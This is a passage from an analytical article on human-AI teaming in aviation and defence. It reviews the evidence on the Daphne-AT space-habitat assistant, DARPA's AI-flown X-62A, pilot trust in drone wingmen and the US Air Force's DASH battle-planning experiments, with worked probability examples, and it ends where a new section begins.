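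*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a 2025 preprint, predicts that European law will keep generative AI out of cockpit assistants for now and that narrower systems will be used instead. Space agencies have gone a little further. Knestel (2025) describes a test in which one crew member on the International Space Station asked a language-model assistant, NealAI, questions while controlling robots remotely. The test shows that the system can operate in orbit, but one astronaut is too few to show that it makes crews better at their work.

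### Daphne-AT and the missing mission control

When Mars is furthest from Earth, a radio message takes about 22 minutes to get there. An astronaut who asked mission control for help would wait at least 44 minutes for an answer. Researchers led by Daniel Selva at Texas A&M University built Daphne-AT to help crews deal with faults in the life-support system during such delays.

*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes Daphne, an assistant that receives live readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range. Daphne then looks for a cause in a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred linked facts about components, their known faults and the procedures for fixing them. The crew can use a graphical display or ask questions in ordinary language. The researchers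 took most of the graph from written procedures, so most of Daphne's answers come from those procedures rather than from a model trained on examples.

In a laboratory experiment by Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024), 12 graduate students tackled five faults with the AI assistant Daphne and five without it in a virtual copy of a NASA habitat. With Daphne, they resolved more faults in less time and reported a lower mental workload. Their overall awareness of the situation did not change significantly, although they reported understanding it better. *Experimental Design & Pilot Testing for ECLSS Anomaly Resolution using Daphne-AT* describes an earlier test with only five people, which also found lower workload with Daphne. Participants in that test said they trusted Daphne.

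The real habitat is the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where volunteers live in isolation as if on a space mission. In the first mission with Daphne, each of the four crew members handled six faults alone, three with Daphne and three without. The crew then handled six harder faults together, again three with Daphne and three without. In all, eight crews of four spent 45 days each in the habitat, according to Texas A&M Engineering. The crews included engineers and pilots. Daphne made no significant difference to how long they took to resolve faults.

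Selva thinks training and experience partly explain why the results differed from those in the laboratory. People who already know the procedures have less to gain from a system that looks them up. With only 32 people, the trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. But HERA's crews resemble astronauts much more than the students do, so their result deserves more weight. Daphne might still help a trained crew on a longer mission, when they face a fault they last practised a year ago.

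### Uncertain and wrong diagnoses

Those comparisons mainly tested whether Daphne helps when it has a useful answer. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when it does not. Participants diagnosed some faults for which Daphne rated one cause clearly the most likely and others for which it was uncertain. Daphne described the likelihood of each cause in words in one session, and gave numbers and detailed reasons in the other.

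People performed significantly worse when Daphne was uncertain, but the fuller explanations reduced the drop in performance. These explanations included both confidence numbers and reasons, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Earlier experiments outside aviation found more benefit from displaying confidence than from explanations, so the numbers may account for most of the improvement.

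An assistant that shows uncertainty is also safer than one that gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If Daphne assigns one cause a 55% chance and another 45%, the crew have an obvious reason to investigate, but if it assigns 95% to the wrong cause, they may go straight to the wrong procedure, like the pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

Dutta (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, proposes a version that asks the crew to check something when two causes fit the readings, then combines their answer with its own data. Suppose the oxygen reading falls, and past experience suggests a 40% chance of a real leak and a 60% chance of a faulty sensor. A crew member takes a reading with a handheld meter, which shows low oxygen 95% of the time if there is a leak and 5% of the time if there is not. If the meter reads low, Bayes' rule gives:

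**probability of a leak = (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 93%**

If the meter reads normal, the probability of a leak falls to about 3%. The check is useful because the meter does not depend on the suspect sensor.

This works only if the true cause is one of Daphne's two candidates. In 1970, after an explosion forced the Apollo 13 crew into their lunar module, carbon dioxide began to build up because the spare filters were the wrong shape. Engineers on the ground designed an adapter from materials on board, including hoses, plastic bags and tape. No procedure for this existed, so a knowledge graph compiled from procedures would not have included the adapter.

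## Fighter pilots and AI-flown aircraft

Daphne advises astronauts, who still carry out every repair. The US Air Force is testing AI that flies a fighter while a pilot watches from the cockpit and can take back control with a switch. It also wants pilots to direct uncrewed wingmen, combat drones that fly themselves. These pilots must also fly their own aircraft, and they can correct a drone only while the radio link works.

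### How the dogfighting agents learned

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military, set up the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to build AI that could dogfight and that pilots would trust. Dogfighting is close combat within sight of the enemy. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), ACE started with dogfighting because pilots must master these basic manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions.

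Eight teams entered DARPA's simulated dogfighting contest in 2020. A 2021 paper describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which it earned points for good results in a simulator. Its designers trained separate programs for different parts of a fight, and another to choose among them as the fight developed. They also tailored the rewards to dogfighting, because an agent that earned points only for a kill would get little guidance early in training.

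The points an agent gains or loses in training determine how much risk it takes. Suppose a kill earns 100 points and a collision loses 100. A head-on attack has a 60% chance of a kill and a 5% chance of a collision, while a safer attack has a 40% chance of a kill and no risk of collision. The head-on attack earns 55 points on average and the safer one 40, so the agent learns to attack head-on. The designers would have to set the collision penalty above 400 points for the agent to learn the safer attack.

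The winning agent, Falco, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. In a New Yorker article by Sue Halpern, reposted in Low (2022), *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*, the pilot says the AI would exploit positions that a human might avoid for fear of a collision. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by Browne, Harp and colleagues, reports that Falco also had exact information about its opponent's position, speed and direction, which the pilot did not. The result therefore shows that Falco could outmanoeuvre a good pilot whose location it was given, but not that it could have located the pilot itself.

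### Safety pilots and flight limits

In December 2022, ACE moved its agents into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems. Strauss (2024) reports in *Up to Speed* that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet* explains that, in the AI-flown jet, the pilot in front ran the tests while a safety pilot behind watched for danger. In 2023, the AI fought a crewed jet. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that it began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to passes at 1,200 mph, less than half a mile apart, and that the safety pilots never had to take over.

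If the two jets closed on each other at 1,200 mph, they would have covered half a mile in 1.5 seconds. A safety pilot can stop an agent that is drifting towards danger, but could hardly correct a sudden wrong turn at that range. By the 3/n rule, 21 flights without a takeover are compatible with a true rate as high as one takeover in seven flights, even if the software had never changed.

Officials withheld the win–loss record on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and described the AI as roughly an even match for an experienced pilot. After landing, he said not having such AI would be a security risk, Fortune (2024) reports.

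The Air Force announced that nobody in the X-62A had touched the controls during Kendall's flight. Browne and colleagues, all Air Force officers, challenged this, and the service corrected its statement. The officers say the AI flew only set parts of each flight and could not take off, land or set up the fight. The opposing aircraft also sent the X-62A a continuous feed of high-quality data about itself.

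A penalty in training discourages an agent from flying too low or too close to another aircraft, but does not prevent it. Engineers can add separate software that checks each command before it reaches the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such a filter, based on a mathematical tool called a control barrier function. Write *h* for the margin left before a limit, such as the height above a minimum altitude, and *k* for a constant that the engineers choose. The basic rule is:

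**rate of change of h ≥ −k × h**

If *k* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the minimum may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 500 feet above it, the limit is 50 feet per second, and at the minimum the aircraft must not descend. A real jet can't stop descending instantly, so the system also works out a backup manoeuvre and blends it into the pilot's commands. The pilot should therefore feel a gradual restriction, unlike the abrupt takeover of Auto GCAS.

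In September 2024, the filter passed all 14 of its tests on the X-62A, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but a human rather than an AI was flying. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a filter on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. The Air Force Test Pilot School tried improved safety rules for autonomous aircraft on the X-62A in April 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, but that account gives no figures. Any such filter also depends on accurate sensor data, because if the sensors misplace the other aircraft, the filter will keep the jet a safe distance from the wrong position.

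### The pilot who switched the AI off

ACE's planners wanted the AI to fly while the pilot directed the wider battle, but a pilot cannot do that while constantly checking the AI. University of Iowa researchers therefore had pilots play a simple battle-management game while an AI flew their simulated fighter. An eye tracker recorded when the pilots looked up to check on the AI, and the pilots could also stop an engagement by "paddling off". The researchers treated both actions as signs of distrust.

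But a pilot who looks up often may just be careful, so it is more useful to compare whether pilots check and intervene more when the AI is about to get them into trouble. The researchers set up some engagements to go badly, and one researcher told Halpern that most pilots trusted the AI when it behaved properly and took over when it did not.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in a DARPA test who turned off an AI assistant, convinced it would endanger him. The article gives no source, but the story may come from a session that Halpern watched in Iowa in 2021. There, an Air National Guard pilot stopped one engagement as an enemy aircraft came up behind and prepared to shoot. The pilot stopped another when there was no immediate danger and the AI might have reached a good attacking position.

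If this is the same case, it was less dramatic than The War Zone reported. The pilot was in a simulator, thought the AI was "cool", and wanted to find out what it could safely do. A graduate student who had helped design the experiment told the pilot that future battle managers would need to learn the opposite habit. That comment seems premature because the pilot was new to the system, some engagements really were traps, and stopping early in a simulator does no harm. Stopping early would be underreliance if the pilot still did it after learning when the AI was reliable.

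Another ACE adviser suggested showing pilots what the AI will do over the next four seconds. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the AI and their other tasks. The system improved the pilots' performance, increased their trust and reduced their workload. The pilots were in real aircraft during combat manoeuvres, but the AI's control of the aircraft was simulated. More trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it, so the next test should include an AI that sometimes fails.

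### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat. In April 2026, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin addressed the lack of real sensors. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet, and an AI agent used the pod's data to fly into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights.

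The X-62A's autonomous intercepts were a real advance because they relied on live sensor data, which is noisy and incomplete, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains. However, a safety pilot was still aboard, and reaching an intercept position is only the start of a fight. Lockheed Martin does not say how many intercepts the AI attempted, or whether the T-38 tried to escape or mislead the sensor.

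Browne and colleagues had argued in 2025 that autonomous fighters faced three nearly insurmountable problems: making sense of imperfect sensor data, the shortage of realistic training data, and deception by an enemy. The April flights weaken the first objection, though following one jet is much easier than sorting friends from enemies when several sensors disagree. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the second, since agents can practise in a simulator without recordings of real battles. But they can practise only against the enemy tactics built into the simulator. As an example of deception, Browne and colleagues cite Marines who defeated a DARPA surveillance system by walking inside a cardboard box. None of the flights described here tested an agent against an enemy trying to fool it.

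The X-62A is one of a kind, so DARPA and the Air Force have also modified a group of standard F-16s for AI tests. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of them in Florida. The pilot aboard monitors the agent and can take control with a switch. These flights show that engineers can fit the equipment without changing the F-16's core software. DARPA plans to use the fleet to test combat beyond visual range and flights with several AI-flown aircraft at once, but the July announcement is not evidence that the AI can do either.

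### What the F-22 pilots commanded

The US uncrewed wingman programme is called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Its first flights directed from a crewed fighter used an older drone, the MQ-20, as a stand-in for the new ones. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 on a mock mission over Nevada, according to The War Zone's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Later tests added more tasks and one of the new drones, Anduril's YFQ-44A.

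| Test | What the pilot did | What the drone did | What was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 and MQ-20, February 2026 | Ordered waypoints, patrols and simulated attacks | Used its sensors and coordinated its manoeuvres | Real attacks |
| F-35 on the ground and MQ-20 in the air | Sent tactical commands from a tablet | Carried them out with onboard software | Giving commands while flying |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Gave broad tactical orders | Worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks | Real attacks and a group of drones |

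The February details come from Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026), and those of the F-35 test come from Airforce Technology. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A had already flown with crewed fighters in the summer, but their pilots did not control it. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that it had also carried out a live-fire test against a simulated target in July.

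The October flight is the most important for the programme because it paired the planned drone with the fighter that will be the first to control it. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* stresses that the pilot left the drone to decide how to carry out each instruction. The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, combat tasks or autonomy software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how difficult the drone's decisions were or how often the pilot had to correct it.

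### Orders, workload and lost links

Fighter pilots already have to fly, interpret sensors, assess threats and decide when to fire, so they can't also steer a drone by hand. They can delegate to different degrees. A pilot who wants a drone to deal with an enemy radar could give it a series of headings, set a route, tell it to search an area, or tell it to attack the radar and ask before firing. Each option leaves the pilot with less work than the one before, but makes the drone's next move harder to predict.

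The pilot also needs a practical way to give the order. A tablet is easy to add to an old cockpit, but the pilot has to look down and touch the right part of the screen, perhaps in a hard turn. The F-35 test could not show whether pilots can do this in flight, because the aircraft was parked. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*, the analyst Heather Penney argues that engineers should not have to guess what pilots need from the interface. The same argument probably applies to SMART, which was designed without controllers' input.

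Pilots also have to choose the right drone. *Evaluating Pilots' Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) describes a simulator experiment in which pilots picked one of four drones to attack each missile site. The drones could differ in fuel, ammunition and missiles, so the pilots had to keep track of what each could still do. Myers had no results to report yet.

A rough calculation shows how many drones a pilot could supervise. Write *s* for the share of time that the pilot can spare from flying, *t* for the time each decision about a drone takes, and *T* for the average time between decisions for one drone. Then:

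**maximum number of drones = s × T / t**

In a hypothetical case, a pilot can spare 40% of the time for supervising drones, and each drone needs a ten-second decision every two minutes. The pilot could manage 4.8 drones, so four in practice. If one of the four starts behaving oddly and the pilot spends ten seconds checking it every 30 seconds, that drone alone takes 33% of the pilot's time. The other three need 25%, which brings the total to 58%, well over the 40% available. These averages understate the difficulty, because in a real fight all four drones may need a decision just when the pilot's own aircraft is in danger.

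The Air Force plans about 1,000 drones for 500 crewed fighters, or two per fighter, according to New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*. The October test used one drone. A test with several drones should measure how long each drone waits for an order and how well the pilot flies in the meantime.

New Atlas describes the pilot as "on the loop", supervising the drone, but the pilot cannot intervene if an enemy jams the radio link. The drone can then either continue unsupervised or return to base. Browne and colleagues report that the Air Force at first wanted drones that could operate without a link, but by late 2024 had made returning to base the default. This prevents unsupervised attacks, but it lets an enemy remove a drone from the battle by jamming its link.

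The enemy could also shoot down the controlling fighter. With four drones under one pilot, a single missile could take five aircraft out of the fight unless another pilot can take over the drones. That handover would give the second pilot more work in the middle of combat. According to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*, the Air Force still has to test the drones under electronic interference and with broken communications, and decide how pilots will authorise weapons.

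### One faulty drone among four

A pilot who loses faith in one drone might doubt the others too. Keller and Rice (2009) found that errors by an unreliable aid also lowered people's trust in reliable ones. Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory and two contractors tested whether the same happens to fighter pilots.

In an experiment described in Dolan's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (2024), thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, each flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. They monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour, and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone was unreliable. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, explain that it lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds,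 a battle manager pointed it out over the headset.

The pilots' trust in the other three drones did not fall significantly. The faulty drone increased their mental workload, which supports the assumption in the calculation above that an unreliable drone takes more attention. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different abilities made no clear difference to the pilots' trust.

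The result is encouraging, but 13 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In a simple comparison of each pilot's trust with and without a faulty drone, only an average change of about 0.6 standard deviations or more would be statistically significant. Lagging in formation is also a mild fault, especially when the drone corrects it. A drone that attacked the wrong target might well make pilots doubt the whole group. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study in other settings.

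When one drone lags, a pilot should sometimes trust the others less too, because drones that run the same software can share a fault. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a software update contains a flaw that makes each drone lag on half of its missions, and that without the flaw each drone lags on 2% of missions. Before take-off, each drone has about a 4% chance of lagging. Once one has lagged, the chance that the update is flawed rises to 57%, and the chance that the next drone will lag rises to 29%. The interface could help by showing whether the fault came from one drone's hardware or from shared software.

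### Wrong advice about targets

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested what happens when the drones' combined advice is wrong. They presented the study at I/ITSEC, a military training and simulation conference, and their employer, CAE USA, paid for it. The participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience.

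Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator, directing four drones from a tablet against enemy air defences. In every mission, they had to decide whether each of five radar signals came from a real target or a decoy. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80% amounted to a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open each drone's own data to check the score. In two missions, they also had to avoid hostile fishing boats.

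The experimenters designed about half of the recommendations to be wrong. Participants' trust, which they rated from 1 to 5 during each mission, averaged 3.82 when the advice was mostly good and 2.37 when it was mostly bad. They also followed the advice less often when it was mostly bad, which was the right adjustment. But they identified fewer of the signals correctly in those missions, even though they could check the underlying data.

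Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored people's trust, because changes later in a mission made no significant difference, but their design can't separate the effect of early accuracy from that of overall accuracy. According to their results, the mission that began with good advice had three right recommendations followed by two wrong ones, while another had three wrong followed by two right. The mission that started well therefore also had better advice overall. (The paper's description of the design gives a different sequence for two missions, but the trust ratings fit the one in the results.) A mission with two right recommendations followed by three wrong ones would help separate the two effects.

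People who reported more trust in a questionnaire after each mission also tended to identify more signals correctly (a correlation of 0.41) and follow more advice (0.48). These correlations combined missions with good and bad advice, and good advice alone would raise trust, accuracy and the amount of advice followed. They therefore do not show that trust improved performance. The ratings participants gave during the missions were not significantly related to performance.

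The pilots scored somewhat higher than the others on general willingness to trust technology, but they were about 17 years older on average. Scielzo and Lin do not report whether the pilots were better at rejecting wrong advice, the comparison that would matter most to an air force.

After each decision, the tablet showed participants whether the signal had been a target or a decoy, so they could discover within minutes that the advice was poor. A pilot who fires at a decoy in combat may not find out until much later, if at all.

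## The US Air Force's battle-planning experiments

Before fighter pilots or their drones can attack a target, someone has to decide which aircraft should go, what they should carry and who should support them. In the US Air Force, air battle managers do much of this work. They watch radar, other sensors and intelligence reports, usually for several pilots at once, and tell the pilots where to fly and how to position their aircraft.

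In April 2025, the Air Force published its doctrine note on human-machine teaming (Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1) and began testing the approach with battle managers in Las Vegas. The series of experiments is called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In a typical round, software developers spend two weeks building decision aids alongside the people who will use them. The Air Force has not named most of the companies and has said little about how their tools work, so some tools may be ordinary automation rather than machine learning.

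### Splitting up the battle manager's job

The Air Force's model of command and control divides the work into 52 specific choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Each of the 2025 rounds took one small part of the model and asked developers to write a "microservice", a small program that does a single job. The three jobs were:

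- Perceive actionable entity: work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield.
- Match effectors: rank the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out an action.
- Generate battle courses of action: add the supporting forces, routes and timing that turn a match into a proposed plan.

If an enemy radar threatens the route of a rescue helicopter, the first program might suggest jamming the radar, bombing it or flying around it. The second might rank a nearby jamming aircraft above a more powerful one an hour away. The third would add a tanker to refuel the jamming aircraft, fighters to protect it and a start time.

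People plan battles slowly because the parts of a plan depend on each other. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, told DefenseScoop that a single task may need weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link at once. The Air Force wants software that drafts plans as a staff officer would but does not issue orders, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

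| Round | Developers | Task | Comparison | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Four companies, one military team | Identify possible actions | Crews without the tools, then with them | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Six companies, one military team | Match weapons to targets | Human-only crews and crews with the tools | Options in under ten seconds, about as accurate as people's |
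| DASH 3, September 2025 | Six companies, one military team | Generate courses of action | Plans from people and plans from software | 97% valid from the best tool, 48% from people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Six companies, one military team | All three tasks in sequence | One crew's work before and after it had the tools | Five or six tasks in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Several companies | Ambiguous problems with no perfect answer | Runs without the tools and with them | No figures |

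### Sevenfold faster decisions in DASH 1

In the first round, US and Canadian battle managers fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that their average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided crews and produced three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge described its errors as "on par with human error".

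Only the sevenfold figure measures people and software working together. The others measure the software's output, whether or not a battle manager would have used it. If "on par" means the same error rate, software that produces three times as many valid solutions also produces three times as many wrong ones.

The battle managers worked without the tools first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but giving a random half of the crews the tools first would show how much it contributed. The battle managers had also helped the developers refine the tools, and crews who weren't involved in that work might gain less.

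### Two accounts of DASH 2

The Department of War's official account of the second round, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than human-only teams, and was as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour.

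Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs DASH, gave The War Zone a more modest account. He said the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's options were viable. A tool might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, partly because two weeks had been too little time to build in checks.

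The software was very fast in every account, but the figures don't match. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, whereas Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came sixteen times faster. Ten options is about three times as many as three, not 30 times. Claude may have been describing a single list, and the official figure may have counted every list the software produced as the battle changed. The 6,000 options for 20 problems average about 300 per problem, which could mean 30 successive lists of ten. The Air Force has not published the data that would settle this.

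A machine can also match human accuracy and still produce many bad plans. In DASH 3, where the task was harder, fewer than half of the plans people made were valid.

### What the 97% measures

In DASH 3, British, Canadian and American operators had to produce complete courses of action. Some tasks were standard for the Air Force, such as planning an air strike or finding somewhere to land aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

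People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of them viable and tactically valid, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The best tool scored 97%. Ohlund said the software could produce plans in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, timing and routes.

Ohlund was cautious about this comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics, but people forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets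 and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

The result still has some value despite this preparation, because war also puts people in unfamiliar situations and having every missile's range on hand is a real advantage. But the experiment compared well-prepared software with badly prepared people. A fairer test of the software's planning ability would give the operators the same tidy data in a searchable table.

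The 97% is also the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans it judged. Suppose six equally good tools each produced valid plans 90% of the time, and evaluators judged 30 plans from each. The highest of the six scores would be about 96% on average, purely because of luck. Luck could therefore make the best tool look better than it is, though it could not plausibly explain the gap between 97% and 48%.

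DASH 3 does not show that developers have solved the weather problem from DASH 2, because its simulation could not fully include weather. People instead announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Ohlund said the team had observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

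### From the software's plan to the approved plan

The 97% measures plans as they left the software, before a person had accepted, changed or rejected them. Human review could raise the figure a lot or hardly at all. Write *v* for the share of the software's plans that are valid, *p* for the share of valid plans that the reviewer approves, and *q* for the share of invalid plans that the reviewer approves. Then:

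**share of approved plans that are valid = (v × p) / (v × p + (1 − v) × q)**

If 70% of a tool's plans are valid, and a careful reviewer approves 95% of the valid plans and 10% of the invalid ones, about 96% of the approved plans are valid. That is almost as high as the best DASH 3 tool's rate without review. If the reviewer instead approves 60% of the invalid plans, only 79% of the approved plans are valid. An air force choosing between tools therefore needs to measure how often reviewers approve invalid plans, which none of the published DASH results report.

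The conditions that produced the 48% would probably make *q* worse. An operator who doesn't know what a jammer can do can hardly tell whether a plan exceeds its capabilities, even though checking a plan is often easier than making one. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the software was valuable because it suggested options people would not have thought of, such as using a satellite in place of a reconnaissance aircraft. Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Battle managers may therefore be least able to check the software's most useful suggestions.

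Operators became more confident in the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at the start of DASH 3 but by the end called some of the output "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Someone who treats a plan as a draft will probably look harder for its faults than someone who treats it as finished, but may check less carefully after months of good drafts.

### Who reads 6,000 options?

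One company's software produced 6,000 options in an hour, 300 for each of 20 problems. At ten seconds per option, a battle manager would need about 16.7 hours to read them all, so keeping up would take 17 people doing nothing else. A battle manager working alone would have three minutes per problem, enough to read 18 of the 300 options.

The DASH 2 tools ranked courses of action (COAs) by how well they fitted the commander's intent, the broad guidance on what an operation should achieve. "Many COAs are explored, but only some are executed," Ohlund told DVIDS. In Ohlund's example, a bomber could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft, and having several plans ready keeps options open as the situation changes.

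Having software compare many plans and show the commander only a few is a reasonable answer to the complaint that there is too much to read. A route planner compares thousands of routes and shows the driver three, and the driver loses nothing by not seeing the rest. But drivers mostly want the fastest route, while a commander has to weigh things that have no common unit, and the software needs numbers to compare them.

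Suppose software is ranking two hypothetical plans to destroy a missile launcher. Plan A has a 90% chance of success and a 4% chance of losing an aircraft, while Plan B has a 75% chance of success and a 1% chance of losing an aircraft. Plan A ranks first if the software counts a lost aircraft as less than five times as bad as a failed attack, and Plan B ranks first if it counts the loss as more than five times as bad. Whoever sets that weight makes much of the decision, and that person may be a programmer who spent two weeks on the software. The battle manager still approves the plan, but from a list that already reflects someone else's view of acceptable risk.

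A person who sees only the top of a ranked list of plans can reject a bad plan there but will miss a better one in 40th place. This omission error would be hard to detect afterwards because the chosen plan might work.

Reading several options offers less protection than it seems to, because they may share a fault. For example, a program that ignores cloud could produce a list of ten options that all use weapons needing a clear view. If 30% of options were invalid and the errors were independent, all ten options on a list would be invalid about six times in a million. But the Department of War reports that one change to one company's algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of its errors came from a single flaw.

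DefenseScoop reported that some tools gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. Explanations have a weak record in experiments, so it would probably be more useful to show the weight given to each risk and let battle managers change it to see whether the order of the plans depends on it. The list could also include the best plan of each distinct kind, to avoid offering ten versions of the same idea.

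### Linking the programs together

The Air Force combined the three functions in May 2026, in a larger experiment called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, software built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the companies' programs. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the battle managers, and developers sat directly behind them to hear their criticism.

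Linking the programs multiplies the options. If one program generates five actions, the next finds five ways to carry out each, and the last produces four alternative support packages for each of those, a single problem has 100 plans. To keep the number manageable, each program has to pass on only its highest-ranked results, so a good option can be discarded before any person sees it.

Errors can also accumulate. If each of three programs gave valid output 97% of the time, and their errors were independent, about 91% of plans would be free of errors. Over all 13 steps, the figure would be 67%. The real result could be better, since a person or a later program may catch an earlier mistake, and some mistakes won't ruin a plan. It could also be worse if a program receives messier data from the previous program than the winning company had prepared for itself in DASH 3.

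Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that with the tools a crew could complete five or six taskings, or assigned problems, in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had previously taken. That is roughly 8 to 12 minutes each. The programs took seconds in earlier rounds, so the crew probably spent most of that time reading, discussing and deciding. A faster program would therefore save little time unless people checked less.

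Sochia compared work done a week apart, so practice may again explain some of the gain. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the earlier results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

MASH also gave operators the same interface whichever company's software was running behind it. This makes the tools easier to learn, and the Air Force can replace one program with a better one without retraining everyone. But British controllers learn the weaknesses of their tools, and battle managers would struggle to do the same if the software changed without any change on screen. The display should at least show them which program produced an option and when that program last changed.

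The latest DASH round took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the Air Force announced the results in September. A Space Force officer led the crew. The rules of engagement sometimes changed mid-scenario. New software measured each run as it happened, so developers and operators could compare results with and without the tools.

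In the official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley writes that the data confirmed that good human-machine teaming can free an operator's attention, but gives no performance figures. Ohlund said the round focused on game theory (the study of choices whose outcome depends on what an opponent does) and on problems without a perfect answer.

These problems are more realistic but harder to score. Evaluators can check whether a tanker carries enough fuel, but a plan's quality depends on how the enemy reacts. A more informative test would have an opposing team fight against plans made by people alone, software alone and both together. An opponent could also learn which plans the software prefers and prepare for them, so always choosing the top-ranked plan might be a mistake even if the ranking is sound.

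### Starsage talks to fighter pilots

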